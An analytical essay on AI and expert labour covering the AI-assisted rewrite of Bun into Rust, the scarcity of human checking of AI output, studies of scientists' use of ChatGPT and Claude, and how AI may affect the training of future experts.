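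4. Claude fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling, then worked through Bun's tests until they passed.

Sumner monitored the work and stepped in when something went wrong. Early on, the copies began undoing one another's changes, so he had Claude rewrite their instructions. When he found a fault, he usually changed the process that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. He could not have checked everything himself. The project recorded 6,502 sets of changes, and spending five minutes on each would have taken about 540 hours, more than twice the 264 hours in 11 days.

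Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite Bun in Rust. The computing for the AI rewrite would have cost $165,000 at public prices. Gergely compares this to one engineer's annual salary in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Anthropic owns Bun, so it had an interest in the project's success.

Gergely lists the conditions that made the rewrite possible, including an engineer who knew the program very well and an unusually thorough set of tests. The tests made about a million checks, and they worked for the new version because they were written in neither Zig nor Rust. The old program also defined exactly what the new one should do. Companies seldom have such a complete description of what they want. The AI companies' own engineers also still step in often.

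### Checking as the scarce work

In the knowledge hierarchy, AI detects its failures and passes those problems up. Suppose instead that it answers every problem without marking which answers are wrong. With AI at 0.94, the expert would face 1,667 answers, 100 of them wrong, and have time to check only 100. On average she would find 6 wrong answers and correct one, whereas she would solve 17 problems if AI reported its failures. With AI at 0.8, her contribution would fall from 75 solutions to 15. An AI that detected its own mistakes could therefore be worth more to her than one that made slightly fewer but didn't detect them.

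Scientists already spend much of their time with AI checking and revising what it produces. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji, who all work for OpenAI, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. They used software to sort the messages so that nobody had to read them. Over half of the average scientist's messages concerned reading or writing. Scientists often asked AI for possible research directions, but when they worked on a specific question, they had usually supplied the question themselves and wanted AI to refine or evaluate it.

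The scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. They did this more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The study cannot show how much they checked the output elsewhere, such as by reading the original papers or repeating a calculation.

OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists. They felt AI had made them nearly twice as fast, but about 45% said that checking and correcting its answers limited its value, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese report on the study. Both figures come from people who had signed up for a free plan because they wanted to use AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, quoted in the report, points out that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse.

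Scientists may also be keeping AI away from the work where they most want help. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that scientists used Claude most for tasks it already did well, not for the problems they considered hardest. That is sensible if detecting a wrong answer to a hard problem takes longer than solving the problem without AI.

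People may not keep the job of checking. In the Bun project, AI reviewers and automatic tests did most of the checking, and in mathematics Lean can check a proof that no person understands. AI reviewers are less reassuring without such tests, because a checker that accepts some wrong answers limits how accurate the whole system can be, and copies of the same model may make the same mistakes. Some faults appear only when people put a plan into practice. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes the economists Agrawal and Gans, who warn that AI's solutions may look persuasive on paper and then fail because of poor data or human factors.

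If AI surpasses the best people at work that has no reliable test, human checking becomes less useful as the work becomes more ambitious. An experienced lawyer could still catch a false citation or an ignored instruction, but might reject a strategy better than any the lawyer could have devised.

### Where future experts will come from

Senior experts usually began by doing junior work. A young lawyer reviews documents and a young accountant reconciles accounts, and employers put up with their mistakes because the work is useful. If AI does this work more cheaply, employers lose the reason to hire people who are still learning. The models above cannot predict what happens next, because they hold each person's knowledge fixed.

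The evidence so far is mixed. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks in which AI took over junior analysts' tasks, leaving the analysts with less contact with senior partners. But they also cite a 2022 survey of merger lawyers, which found that juniors had moved on to more complex work and to dealing with clients. Juniors might learn faster if AI removes the dull part of the job, as long as someone senior still has a reason to involve them.

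People who do advanced work with AI may not learn from that work. After the Boston Consulting Group experiment, the consultants who had used ChatGPT were no better than the others at answering technical questions without it. They were also worse at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, which people need to know to supervise AI. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that makes its wearer stronger only while they have it on. Their participants did only two short tasks, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about what people would learn over several years.

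An employer could pay people to train even if they produced little of value. Suppose a trainee costs $100,000 a year and AI could do the same work for $20,000. If training lasts eight years and one trainee in ten becomes a leading expert, each expert costs an extra $6.4 million, or $256,000 a year on top of salary over a 25-year career. Some firms could afford this, but many would prefer to hire experts trained by competitors, and if every firm did that, nobody would train experts. The cost per expert would be lower if the other nine trainees became useful professionals, but AI that matched strong professionals would reduce their value too.

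It is hard to know in advance who will be among the best, so employers can't reliably save money by training only a few promising people. If ability follows a normal curve and employers choose trainees at random, the best of 10,000 will be about 3.9 standard deviations above average and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A profession that trained 90% fewer people would probably have less able top experts a generation later, even if it trained everyone just as well.

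AI can also improve training. Young chess players now practise with programs far stronger than any human coach. Companies could let junior engineers practise on simulated customers like those in FDE-Gym, and trainees could work through simulations of a rare crisis many times in a year. But chess players can support themselves because people enjoy watching and learning from human players, and accountants are unlikely to have that source of income.

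The effect on training and hiring depends on how long the best experts stay ahead of AI. Someone who begins eight years of training in 2027 will finish in 2035. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will probably have passed the best experts by then, and the trainee won't have needed much of that training for a job. If Ord's longer estimates are right, employers will still need senior people in 2035, and a profession that stopped hiring juniors in 2027 will need another eight years to train new senior people.
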